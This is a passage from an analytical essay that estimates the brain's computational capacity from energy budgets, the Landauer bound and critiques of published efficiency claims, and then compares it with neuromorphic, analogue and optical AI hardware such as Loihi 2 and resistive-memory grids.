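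These numbers of memory variables are close to the 10 to 20 needed to imitate the pyramidal cell. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the optimum changes with the size of the network and all the results come from one kind of model. Still, the experiments give some reason to think that arithmetic inside a neuron can be a good use of computation. They don't show that simple neurons are inadequate, because adding more neurons of the same complexity also improved performance. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), a further study of these networks, concludes that the benefit of matching a neuron's connections to the layout of its sensory input depends on how complex the neuron is. The best amount of arithmetic per neuron may therefore depend on how the neuron is connected.

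### How to settle the question

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living pyramidal neuron something that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith says success at a task thought to require a very large network would be very strong evidence for a high operation count. Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

The choice of task would matter, because a single threshold unit can learn to tell handwritten zeros from ones almost perfectly, and a neuron that did the same would prove very little. Researchers would need a task on which the best simple model fails even when given the same inputs as the neuron. If the neuron failed, the result would be ambiguous, because it might be able to compute the answer but have no way of learning to do so in a dish.

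A more direct experiment would measure how a living neuron responds to known inputs. Researchers would activate several hundred synapses in many patterns, some scattered and some clustered on one branch, and repeat each pattern to see how much the cell's response varies. They could fit models of increasing size to some of the patterns and test them on the others. The smallest model that predicted the cell's response as well as one repetition predicts another would show how much arithmetic is enough for that cell. Researchers can already activate chosen synapses one after another in brain slices, but not in arbitrary patterns.

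Even this wouldn't show how much of the cell's behaviour the rest of the brain uses. To find out, researchers would have to do something like the surgeon's replacement in a living animal. They would silence a group of pyramidal neurons during a task that depends on them, use each model to predict those neurons' spikes from their recorded inputs, and deliver the predicted spikes to the cells the neurons normally reach. If the animal performed normally with Izhikevich's model, 10^15 FLOP/s would look adequate for firing decisions. If it needed something like the Branch-ELM, the figure would be nearer 10^17. If only the seven-layer network restored normal performance, an estimate of 10^21 would become credible.

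## What the brain's energy use shows

Researchers can't yet run these experiments, but they can measure how much power the brain uses. It runs on 20 watts, while a computer that matches it seems to need megawatts. This difference alone doesn't show that the brain does a lot of computation that nobody has counted. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices we know, but concede that we may not know how efficient the brain is per FLOP until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

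That concession matters because a power measurement gives only a product:

energy per task = operations per task × energy per operation

The brain's energy use is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the average energy per operation. It can be low because the brain needs few operations or because each one takes little energy. Uncounted operations don't help to explain it. If the brain does a thousand times as many operations as the standard count, each must take a thousandth of the energy, and the total is still low because each operation takes so little. So low power is evidence of energy-efficient hardware or of methods that need few operations, and anyone who infers hidden computation from it needs separate evidence about what the operations are.

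Some comparisons mistakenly measure the energy needed to simulate a brain. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023), in which mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation uses as its benchmark the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The result is therefore an estimate of the energy needed to simulate cells on present hardware, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the brain's own computation.

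### Where the energy goes

The analysis that Lennie used to estimate firing rates also shows how the cortex uses its energy. Maintaining resting potentials uses 28 per cent of the total in neurons and another 10 per cent in glia. Reversing the ion movements caused by spikes uses 13 per cent, and the calcium movements and recycling that accompany transmitter release use less than 2 per cent. Nearly half goes to processes unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials inside cells. If the cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's 20 watts, spikes account for only about 1.1 watts.

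A little over half the energy of a spike goes to the currents it sets off in receiving cells, and a third goes to carrying it along the axon. The currents in receiving cells use about 1.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike. In Lennie's model, the average neuron makes 17,500 synapses and half of them fail to release transmitter, so each successful transmission uses about 140,000 ATP molecules. At roughly 10^-19 joules per molecule, that is 1.4 × 10^-14 joules. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a similar figure, 10^-14 joules, from the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Dividing the cortex's total power by the number of successful transmissions per second gives more than 20 times as much, because the total includes the energy for keeping the cells alive and ready to fire.

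Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the energy by function. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These categories differ from Lennie's, and the split depends on how Levy and Calvert define computation. But if it is roughly right, eliminating the energy used for computation would save less than 3 per cent of the 3.6-watt total. The brain's low power use would then be due much more to sending few signals than to using little energy to add them up.

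Digital chips have a similar imbalance. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, close to the 14 femtojoules that a synaptic event takes in the receiving cell. Fetching the numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much as adding them. The brain avoids most of the energy use of fetching because a synapse stores its weight where it is used.

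### Operations per joule

Sarpeshkar (1998) estimated that the brain performs 3.6 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second on 12 watts, or 3 × 10^14 per joule. That rate per second is three times the event rate in his 2010 book and more than three times the top of the standard count. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) repeated the calculation with an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 20 watts. The result was 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, lower than the 1998 figure by a factor of about 10 to 90.

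For comparison, Nvidia's specification for its B200 data-centre chip gives about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision on up to 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10^12 per joule. At 4-bit precision, the chip does twice as many. How far ahead the brain is depends on how many of the chip's operations one synaptic event is worth:

| Estimate for the brain | Events per joule | Brain's lead at 1 operation per event | Brain's lead at 100 operations per event |
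|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpeshkar, 1998 | 3 × 10^14 | 67 times | 6,700 times |
| Olin-Ammentorp | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 | 0.8 to 8 times | 80 to 800 times |
| Standard count on 20 watts | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^13 | 0.1 to 11 times | 11 to 1,100 times |

The brain may therefore be ten times less efficient than the chip or thousands of times more efficient, though its power use hardly changes from row to row. Using the brain's great efficiency to argue for a high value for each event is circular, because the efficiency figure already assumes such a value.

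Sandberg remarks, in discussing a claim by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, that you can get any energy figure you like by choosing the number of operations first. Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, but he didn't give his brain model. At the average of 25 nanojoules per operation that Sandberg used for computers of the time, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second. At the B200's theoretical efficiency, that many would take about 90 megawatts, and 10^15 would take about 220 watts.

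The chip's figure is a peak that real programs seldom reach, largely because of the energy and time they need to fetch data. Olin-Ammentorp surveyed 170 AI chips and found that most did fewer than 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, the lower end of his range for the brain, though some using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. Language models reduce the energy for fetching by batching, which means handling requests from many users together so that each weight fetched from memory serves all of them. For a batch of b requests, the energy for each token (a word or part of a word) is roughly:

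energy per token = m + k/b

Here k is the energy for loading the weights and m is the energy for processing each request. With invented values of 50 units for k and 1 for m, a token takes 51 units for a single user and 2 in a batch of 50. This is why a chip can look efficient in a data centre and wasteful in a robot that handles only its own requests. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token.

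A brain serves one person at a time with its whole memory available. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, based on 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest chip in his survey holds 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. At around a kilowatt each, they would use between 200 kilowatts and 2 megawatts, even if the task needed only a small part of their arithmetic capacity. The brain's advantage here comes from how it stores and moves data.

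### The Landauer bound

Physics sets one limit that doesn't depend on what a synaptic event is worth. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Erasing sets a memory to 0 whatever it held before, so afterwards nothing in the memory shows which of the two values it had. That lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

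1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives about 3 × 10^21 for a brain on 10 watts, which agrees. Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the value at body temperature.

Landauer's bound applies to erased bits, and a FLOP may erase many or none. If a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, it loses seven or eight bits, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. If it also keeps one of the original numbers, it loses nothing, because subtraction recovers the other. Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for reversible steps like this. A reversible computer would fill up with intermediate results, but it could clear them by copying out its answer and then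 running backwards.

Reversible computing is hard to do in practice. Stiefel and Coggan think it is unlikely to work at the speeds that conventional processors need. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists mostly ignore it because they see it as a non-starter. Neurons don't look reversible, since ions rush through open channels and the cell has to use ATP to pump them back.

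If each of the brain's operations erases at least one bit, the brain does at most 7 × 10^21 operations per second, so the brain itself can't be doing 10^30. This limit is also hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons literally carry out the arithmetic of Beniaguev's seven-layer network. At 8 bits erased per operation, the network's 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice the limit.

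However, the bound doesn't limit the number of operations a computer needs to simulate the brain, so a high estimate of that number can be correct even if it exceeds the number of operations 20 watts could power.

Sandberg's comparison mixes up these two quantities. He divided his bound among 8,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons, which allows each synapse 20 million erasures per second. Simulating a synapse with Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take 1.2 million FLOP/s, only about 17 times less, and he concluded that synapses are fairly efficient. With the corrected energy per bit, the gap is about 7 times. But the 1.2 million FLOP/s is the computation needed to simulate a synapse, rather than the computation the synapse itself performs.

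Sandberg gets a very different answer from estimating how much information a network loses as it runs. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf studied a simple spiking model in which small differences between starting states grow, so an observer with limited precision gradually loses track of the network's state. They found that the network loses roughly one bit per neuron per spike. With 10^11 neurons firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires at least about 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses nearly 10^11 times that minimum. Sandberg calls the bound very weak, and it depends on treating one spike as something like one irreversible yes-or-no decision.

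### Claims that the brain is near the limit

In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated from cells in the blowfly's retina that neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy to transmit a bit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives a similar figure, about 10^5 kT per bit, for a chemical synapse, and Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the ideal energy. But Ma and Guo claim that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. Their work has since appeared in *National Science Review*, and Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* presents the result as a finding about the brain.

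Ma and Guo didn't measure any energy. They began with an estimate of the brain's storage capacity, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes or about 6 × 10^19 bits, and turned it into a speed by assuming that the brain goes through its whole memory every 50 milliseconds. Each operation uses three 64-bit numbers, two as inputs and one as output:

6 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s

They then assumed that each operation erases both inputs, or 128 bits:

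6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 ≈ 2.37 watts

They compared this with the 3 watts they allow for computing and communication, and 3 ÷ 2.37 is about 1.26.

The number of bits per operation cancels out of these two steps, leaving the assumption that the brain erases two thirds of its memory every 50 milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with the brain's ability to retain memories.

The storage estimate is no more plausible. It assumes that the brain can distinguish moments as short as the Planck time, 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds, which many physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. At that resolution, the timing of an event within a 20-millisecond window can carry 138 bits, compared with about 4.3 bits at a resolution of 1 millisecond. Ma and Guo suggest that neurons' actual resolution might be between attoseconds and picoseconds, but even a picosecond is a billion times shorter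 than a millisecond.

The result also depends on which of their estimates they use. The 7.48 × 10^18 bytes figure assumes that groups of neurons nest inside larger groups in a fractal pattern, with each level multiplying the possible states. Without the nesting, but still using the Planck time, they get 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. The same steps then give a minimum of 0.0026 watts, and the brain would use about 1,150 times that.

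The 3-watt figure is also questionable. Ma and Guo cite Lennie for a budget that sets aside about 9 watts for maintaining body temperature, but his budget has no such item. All the energy the brain uses, including for signalling, ends up as heat anyway.

Ma and Guo treat the small gap between 2.37 and 3 watts as support for their estimate of the brain's capacity. But staying below a physical limit shows only that the limit doesn't rule the estimate out, and every smaller estimate also stays below it. Laughlin's range fits much better with what is known about synapses. The currents from one synaptic event take 14 femtojoules, nearly five million times the energy needed to erase a bit.

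Jacob Cannell makes a more careful argument for near-optimal brains. He compares the brain with the best machine that could do the same job using irreversible steps. He treats a synaptic event as reading a stored weight, doing a low-precision multiplication and addition, and possibly changing the weight slightly, rather than as erasing one bit. He also argues that sending signals along wires takes a certain amount of energy per unit of distance. The brain keeps this energy low by moving only the outputs of neurons and leaving the weights where they are. He concludes that the brain comes close to the best any irreversible computer could do on about 10 watts.

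Cannell thinks the brain is efficient because a plain synaptic event is hard to carry out with much less energy than the brain uses. His argument doesn't require a high operation count. He puts the brain at about 10^14 synaptic events per second, well within the standard range.

Cannell's physics is in dispute. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered money for serious examination of his claims, including those about wires and the Landauer limit. Critics reply that moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no thermodynamic minimum. Cannell models each wire as a capacitor that a signal has to charge along its whole length, which would take about 4 × 10^-10 joules per metre for a 2.5-volt signal. Ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data along 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end, or roughly a hundredth of that energy per bit per metre. The model may describe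 short wires on a chip quite well, but it doesn't apply to all communication.

Synapses also seem to operate further above the thermal minimum for analogue multiplication than Cannell suggests. By the rule that each extra bit of precision takes four times the energy, the minimum for 8 bits is about 65,000 kT, or 0.28 femtojoules. A synaptic event takes 50 times as much. That is about 3,000 times the minimum for 5 bits, and random release makes a single event much less precise than 5 bits. Cannell can fairly answer that real circuits never reach the thermal minimum, but then his case depends on how close engineers could get, which is much harder to prove.

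A further objection is that each event uses thousands of transmitter molecules and even more ions, which the cell must then recover or pump back. Some of this redundancy makes signals reliable, but it may also reflect the limits of what evolution could build out of cells. The same goes for using many neurons to represent one quantity. A brain could carry out each event about as well as possible and still use far more events than the task needs. Wolpert thinks the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has heavily optimised it for thermodynamic efficiency. He adds that we know too little about how the brain computes to even state the problem precisely.

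### Energy per task

We can avoid some of these problems by comparing the energy that people and machines use to produce the same thing. Olin-Ammentorp does this for words. People talk at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses:

20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

He compared this with published measurements for 12 language models running on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word. The models generally used less energy per word than people did, as long as they ran in large enough batches.

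Energy per word is different from energy per completed task, though. If someone spends an hour writing a 500-word summary, their brain uses 72,000 joules, or 144 per word. A model that used 6 joules per word could write 12,000 words of notes and drafts before it used as much. But a model that makes many long attempts at a problem could easily use more than a person who sees the answer quickly. The comparison also includes the energy the person's brain uses for seeing, hearing and staying alive, but leaves out the rest of the body, which would bring the person's total to about 100 watts.

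The energy comparison favours people much more when it comes to learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. Olin-Ammentorp's figures suggest a smaller gap for a model with 10 billion parameters. He equates its training to 25 years of human life at 100 watts, which is about 22 megawatt-hours. Training larger models can take thousands of megawatt-hours. But any number of users can share a trained model, whereas each person has to learn for themselves. Once the smaller model has written 13 billion words, its training adds only about 6 joules per word.

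The smaller model may also need far fewer operations per word than the brain. It uses each parameter about once per token, for a multiplication and an addition, so a word of two tokens takes about 4 × 10^10 operations. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would do 3 × 10^14 operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, over 7,000 times as many. A machine could therefore use less energy per word than a person even if each of its operations took thousands of times as much energy as the brain's. But most of the brain's operations probably aren't involved in choosing the next word, and a model of that size can't do everything a person can.

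## What brain-inspired chips have achieved

If analogue physics, spikes or collective dynamics save the brain energy, engineers should be able to build machines that save energy in the same way. They have been trying for more than thirty years to build such machines, which Mead called neuromorphic, meaning that their circuits copy features of neurons. If a neuromorphic chip did a useful task with far less energy than the best conventional chip, that would be good evidence that the copied feature matters. Failure would be weaker evidence that the feature doesn't matter, because the engineers might have copied it badly or left out something it depends on.

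### How the machines work

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip laid out somewhat like a nervous system. It has 120 cores, each of which stores the weights and current states of a group of neurons. Each neuron is a short program. When the program produces an output, the chip sends a message to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. Those cores look up the weights, update the neurons and send further messages if necessary. Every core then waits for the others to finish before the next time step starts. A neuron that receives no messages needs hardly any computation, and the weights stay in the cores that use them. SpiNNaker2, developed at universities in Dresden and Manchester, has a similar design, with about 150 general-purpose processors on each chip. Neither chip uses analogue processing, so they mainly test whether it helps to send few messages and keep memory close to the arithmetic.

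BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 physical circuits that behave like neurons. In each circuit, a capacitor represents the neuron's membrane. When a spike arrives, a synapse circuit sends a small current to the capacitor, adding to its charge, which slowly leaks away. This physical process sets the voltage, so no program has to calculate it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit sends out a digital spike and resets the capacitor. The capacitors charge quickly, and the chip runs about 1,000 times faster than real neurons. But it can't imitate more neurons by taking longer, as a digital chip can, because each neuron needs its own circuit.

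Analogue in-memory computing copies much less of the brain. It leaves out the neuron and keeps only the idea of storing a weight in the place that does the multiplication, so that nothing has to fetch it. The hardware is a grid of wires with a tiny resistor joining each row to each column. The conductance of each resistor represents one weight. To multiply the weights by a list of inputs, the chip applies each input to its row as a voltage. Ohm's law sets the current through each resistor, and each column wire adds up the currents that reach it:

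I_i = Σ G_ij V_j

Here V_j is the voltage on row j, G_ij is the conductance between row j and column i, and I_i is the total current in column i. If a column has resistors of 20 and 30 microsiemens, and their rows are at 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the resistors carry 2 and 6 microamps, and the column carries their sum, 8 microamps. A grid with 1,000 wires in each direction does a million multiplications at once. The chip can represent a negative weight by using two resistors and subtracting one current from the other.

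### Converting the results back to digital

The column currents are analogue, but most of a computer works with digital numbers. One type of converter has to turn each digital input into a voltage, and another has to measure each output current. In a grid with N rows and N columns, N² multiplications share N conversions of each type. If one multiplication takes energy a, and an input conversion and an output conversion together take c, then:

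energy per multiplication = (N²a + Nc) ÷ N² = a + c/N

Suppose, using invented values, that a is 1 unit and c is 1,000. Each multiplication takes 63.5 units in a grid with 16 rows and 16 columns, 16.6 with 64 of each, and about 2 with 1,024 of each. Conversion outweighs the analogue saving in a small grid but adds little in a very large one.

Wire resistance limits how large a grid can be, because the voltage drops along each row and the most distant resistors receive the wrong input. A larger grid's output also covers a wider range. If positive and negative products are about equally common, their total typically grows as √N, and the converter needs ½ log₂ N more bits to keep the same absolute error. Under the rule that each extra bit takes four times the energy, each conversion then takes N times as much, which cancels the saving. But neural networks usually tolerate an error that grows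 in proportion to the total, so their designers can use the same low-precision converter for a larger grid.

Even so, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, warn of an "ADC wall" in networks with many layers, where analogue-to-digital conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analogue computation. (Some of them work for anabrid, which builds analogue computers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.) A chip could avoid most conversions by passing analogue signals directly from one layer to the next, but the signals would then have to stay accurate despite the noise and manufacturing differences of every layer.

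### Spiking chips and language models

An early attempt to save energy with spikes shows that the saving can easily disappear. In *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016) trained ordinary image-recognition networks and then replaced their units with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They assumed that a synaptic event on a neuromorphic chip would take 0.08 times the energy of a FLOP on standard hardware, and a neuron update 0.25 times, but they didn't run the networks on such a chip.

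On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the spiking network was 0.76 times as efficient as the original. Its neurons fired at an average of 148 Hz and it processed each picture for 200 milliseconds, so each connection carried about 30 spikes. Each spike took the energy of 0.08 FLOP, for a total of 2.4 FLOP per connection. The original network needed one multiplication and one addition per connection, or 2 FLOP. If each connection had carried only one spike, the spiking network would have been about nine times as efficient as the original, even after allowing for the neuron updates.

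Other settings were more efficient. Showing each photograph for 60 milliseconds gave twice the original's efficiency, though the error rose from 16.5 to 17.5 per cent. On handwritten digits, where the neurons fired at about 10 Hz, the estimated gain was 6 to 14 times. Sending a number as spikes is inefficient if the receiver has to count 30 of them.

Engineers have since changed both the chips and the networks. Loihi 2's messages can carry whole numbers, so one message can replace many spikes. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to use these messages. Most of its weights can only be −c, 0 or c, so it mainly adds and subtracts. It also summarises earlier text in a fixed set of running variables, which a core can keep in its own memory. With 8-bit weights and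 16-bit signals, the model did as well as it had at its original precision.

They compared it with models of similar size on an Nvidia Jetson, a small chip for robots and other devices, and with the same model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Each chip handled one request at a time. The figures are millijoules per token at the text length that suited each combination best:

| Chip and model | Writing | Reading |
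|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Llama-type model (400 million parameters) | 719 | 6.8 |
| Jetson, Qwen (500 million parameters) | 785 | 4.4 |
| H100, adapted model | 9,800 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as the Jetson and generated tokens nearly three times as fast. This is one of the better results for a neuromorphic chip because the task is one people care about. But Abreu and colleagues call their figures preliminary estimates, and the comparison has several weaknesses.

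The Jetson's models used 16-bit numbers. A chip that serves one user has to fetch nearly every weight for each token it writes, so 8-bit weights might cut its energy use by almost half. Qwen would then need roughly 400 millijoules, the same as Loihi 2. The H100 used so much energy for writing because one small model leaves most of the chip idle. When it read a long text and could process many tokens together, it used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy.

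The adapted model was also less accurate than Qwen, averaging 39.6 per cent on six standard multiple-choice tests against Qwen's 51.1. Guessing would score about 33, so Qwen's margin over guessing was nearly three times the adapted model's. Abreu and colleagues reasonably attribute much of the gap to Qwen's training, since a conventional model of the same size as the adapted one, with similar training, scored only 41.1. Still, someone choosing a machine today would have to give up a lot of accuracy to save that energy.

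### Attention with leaking capacitors

The largest claimed energy saving is in attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to earlier ones. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by all the stored keys to score each earlier token, then adds up the stored values, weighted by those scores. A conventional chip must fetch all the keys and values again for every new token.

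Grids of resistors suit a network's ordinary weights because, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains, a chip can write them once and reuse them for the life of the model. These grids don't suit attention, because every token adds a new key and value, and resistive memory is slow to write and wears out. In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) designed a grid that stores the keys and values as charge on capacitors instead. One grid computes the attention scores and passes them to another as pulses of varying length, with no analogue-to-digital converter in between. Inputs have 4 bits of precision, stored values have 3 and outputs have 5.

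In simulations, a version of the small language model GPT-2 with this kind of attention averaged 41.8 per cent on standard language tests, even though it used only 3-bit memory. The public GPT-2 averaged 43.0 per cent, and a conventional model with matched training averaged 41.5 per cent. Leroux and colleagues estimate that the circuits would compute attention 100 times as fast as an H100 and use 70,000 times less energy.

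The estimate comes from simulated circuits, and the 70,000 depends heavily on what the H100 was doing. GPT-2's attention has 144 parts, called heads, and each needs 6.1 nanojoules per token in the new design. With 1,024 stored tokens and 64 numbers in each list, a head does:

2 × 1,024 × 64 = 131,072 multiplications, or about 262,000 operations with the additions

At the B200's peak of 4.5 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, these operations would take 58 nanojoules, so the new design would be only about ten times as efficient. The H100 used several thousand times those 58 nanojoules per head. Some of the gap is a real weakness of conventional chips, because batching doesn't help with fetching keys and values when every user has different ones. Much of the rest probably comes from running a very small task on a very large chip.

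Attention is also only part of the model. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take about 250 million operations per token, while attention takes 38 million. If energy use were proportional to the number of operations, eliminating the energy used for attention would save 13 per cent of the total. Attention accounts for a larger share of the operations when a model handles longer texts. In the new design, digital control uses 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules, so better analogue circuits could reduce that 6.1 by only about a third.

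The charge on the capacitors leaks too. In the simulations, it fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and a new token arrives every 0.8 microseconds. At a more ordinary 100 tokens per second, 1,024 tokens would take about ten seconds. Leroux and colleagues point to newer transistors that can hold charge for several seconds, but even those might need refreshing.

### Equation solvers and optical computers

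Analogue computers are usually imprecise, but in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) solved equations to 24 bits with resistors that each store only 3. To solve Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and b a known list of numbers, they used a feedback circuit that settles to a rough answer for x. They then multiplied A by this answer precisely, subtracted the result from b to find the error, and fed the error into the rough solver to get a correction. Each cycle added about 3 bits, so ten cycles were enough to invert a 16 × 16 matrix to 24 bits. By the fourfold rule, representing a 24-bit number as one analogue quantity would take about 4 × 10^12 times as much energy as a 3-bit one.

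The precise multiplication still takes many steps. The machine splits each weight into groups of 3 bits and each input into single bits, multiplies the pieces separately, and combines the results digitally. In a 12-bit example with a 4 × 4 matrix, three cycles took 288 low-precision passes through the grid and produced 1,152 output readings. An ordinary processor can solve the same four equations with about 60 arithmetic operations. Larger grids perform many more multiplications per reading, so the method would compare better at a useful size.

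Zuo and colleagues report that their approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors and 100 times the energy efficiency at the same precision. They measured the precision, but their working machine was a circuit board and a memory chip controlled by a personal computer. According to an article on the website of Peking University (2025), where the team works, the thousandfold speed would depend on future improvements.

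*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built at Microsoft that multiplies with light. Sixteen tiny lamps represent the inputs by their brightness, a screen dims the light according to the weights, and sensors add up what gets through. Analogue electronics then apply a nonlinear function and send the result back to the lamps. This loop repeats until the signal stops changing, which takes about 180 nanoseconds for the image tasks. The machine converts the signal to digital only after the loop ends. The repeated passes also pull the signal back towards the right answer when noise disturbs it.

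The machine classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with 9-bit weights, and was slightly more accurate than a conventional network with the same number of parameters. But a conventional computer first reduced each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, using 12,544 weights. In the basic version, the optical part held 256 weights, about 2 per cent of the total. Reading out a stable answer took 6.4 microseconds, 36 times as long as computing it.

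Kalinin and colleagues project that a much larger version would do 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, over 100 times as many as the best graphics chips. However, their network takes about nine passes to produce each answer, and the projection counts the operations in every pass. If a conventional network of the same size could do the task in one pass on a graphics chip, the larger version would produce about 12 times as many answers per joule.

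Existing analogue chips achieve much less than projections like this one. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes a speech-recognition system that stored 45 million weights across five analogue chips and reached up to 1.24 × 10^13 operations per joule. This is 2.8 times the B200's peak at 8 bits and 1.4 times its peak at 4 bits, although the B200 is newer and has smaller transistors. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* mentions related designs, including a 64-core in-memory chip from IBM and processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence that combine light with electronics.

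### Other reasons the gains shrink

Small manufacturing differences make the weights vary from one analogue chip to the next, so a network that works on one chip may do worse on another. Ulmann and colleagues explain that engineers have to train the network on the chip that will run it, or at least adjust it there, and may have to repeat this as the resistors drift. Researchers call this mortal computation, because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails. Brains have the same limitation. A company with 10,000 digital chips can train a model once and copy it to all of them, but with analogue chips it might have to adjust the model separately for each one.

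Large models are also hard to run on resistive memory. A conventional chip can run a model much bigger than its fast memory by loading a few weights at a time. Resistive grids need a permanent place for every weight, because rewriting the cells takes time and energy and wears them out. A model with a billion weights would fill about 244,000 grids of 64 × 64. If the layers run one after another for a single user, most of the grids are idle at any moment.

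Spiking chips save energy by skipping inactive neurons, but each message needs extra work to find its destination and the right weight. If this makes an operation take five times as much energy as on a conventional chip, a spiking chip with 1 per cent of its neurons active at each step would use a twentieth of the energy. With 20 per cent active it would use the same amount, and with all of them active it would use five times as much. Language models and image networks usually have many active units, partly because their designers had no reason to limit the number. In the model on Loihi 2, about 35 per cent of the three-valued weights are zero, so skipping them avoids only about a third of the additions.

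This may be why neuromorphic chips seem to perform best on signals in which little happens for long periods. They are better suited to a sensor that monitors all day for one particular sound than to a chatbot. Activity in the brain seems to be similarly sparse, with most neurons silent at any moment.

### Whether the software is to blame

Defenders of neuromorphic hardware reply that these comparisons are unfair because researchers have spent decades fitting their algorithms to digital chips. Olin-Ammentorp borrows the term "hardware lottery" from Sara Hooker for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Today's language models learn by gradient descent on large blocks of numbers, which graphics chips handle well. If researchers had had cheap analogue chips instead, they might have developed other methods and found graphics chips disappointing.

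Ulmann and colleagues say that backpropagation, the backward calculation used to train networks by gradient descent, suits analogue hardware poorly because it usually needs extra circuits, and mismatches between devices distort the errors. They describe an alternative, equilibrium propagation, for networks that settle as Hopfield's does. The circuit first settles freely, then settles again while a weak force nudges its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. The method doesn't have to send errors backwards, and because the same imperfect circuit does both runs, the training allows for its imperfections.

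Leroux and colleagues provide some direct evidence that fitting software to the hardware matters. When they moved their language model onto simulated versions of their capacitor circuits, which they call gain cells, its perplexity was 1,757, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,757 equally likely words. After they rescaled the signals in each layer to suit the circuits, perplexity fell to 21. Anyone testing the hardware without this step would have concluded that it was useless.

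So the reply is a good reason not to treat today's results as final, but it doesn't show that better software would produce a large advantage. Software written for unusual hardware can also end up helping conventional hardware. Kalinin and colleagues, for example, also simulated their optical machine on ordinary digital hardware and tested the simulation on a set of hard optimisation problems. It was up to 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial program, and found new best solutions to two of the problems.

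Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic engineers should work on dense, inexpensive memory next to the arithmetic, on learning during use, and on avoiding conversions between analogue and digital. He doesn't think they should try to beat graphics chips at multiplication, because companies are already improving that very quickly. This seems sensible, and the brain's lead over conventional chips also looks most secure in the areas he recommends.

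### What would count as a clear advantage

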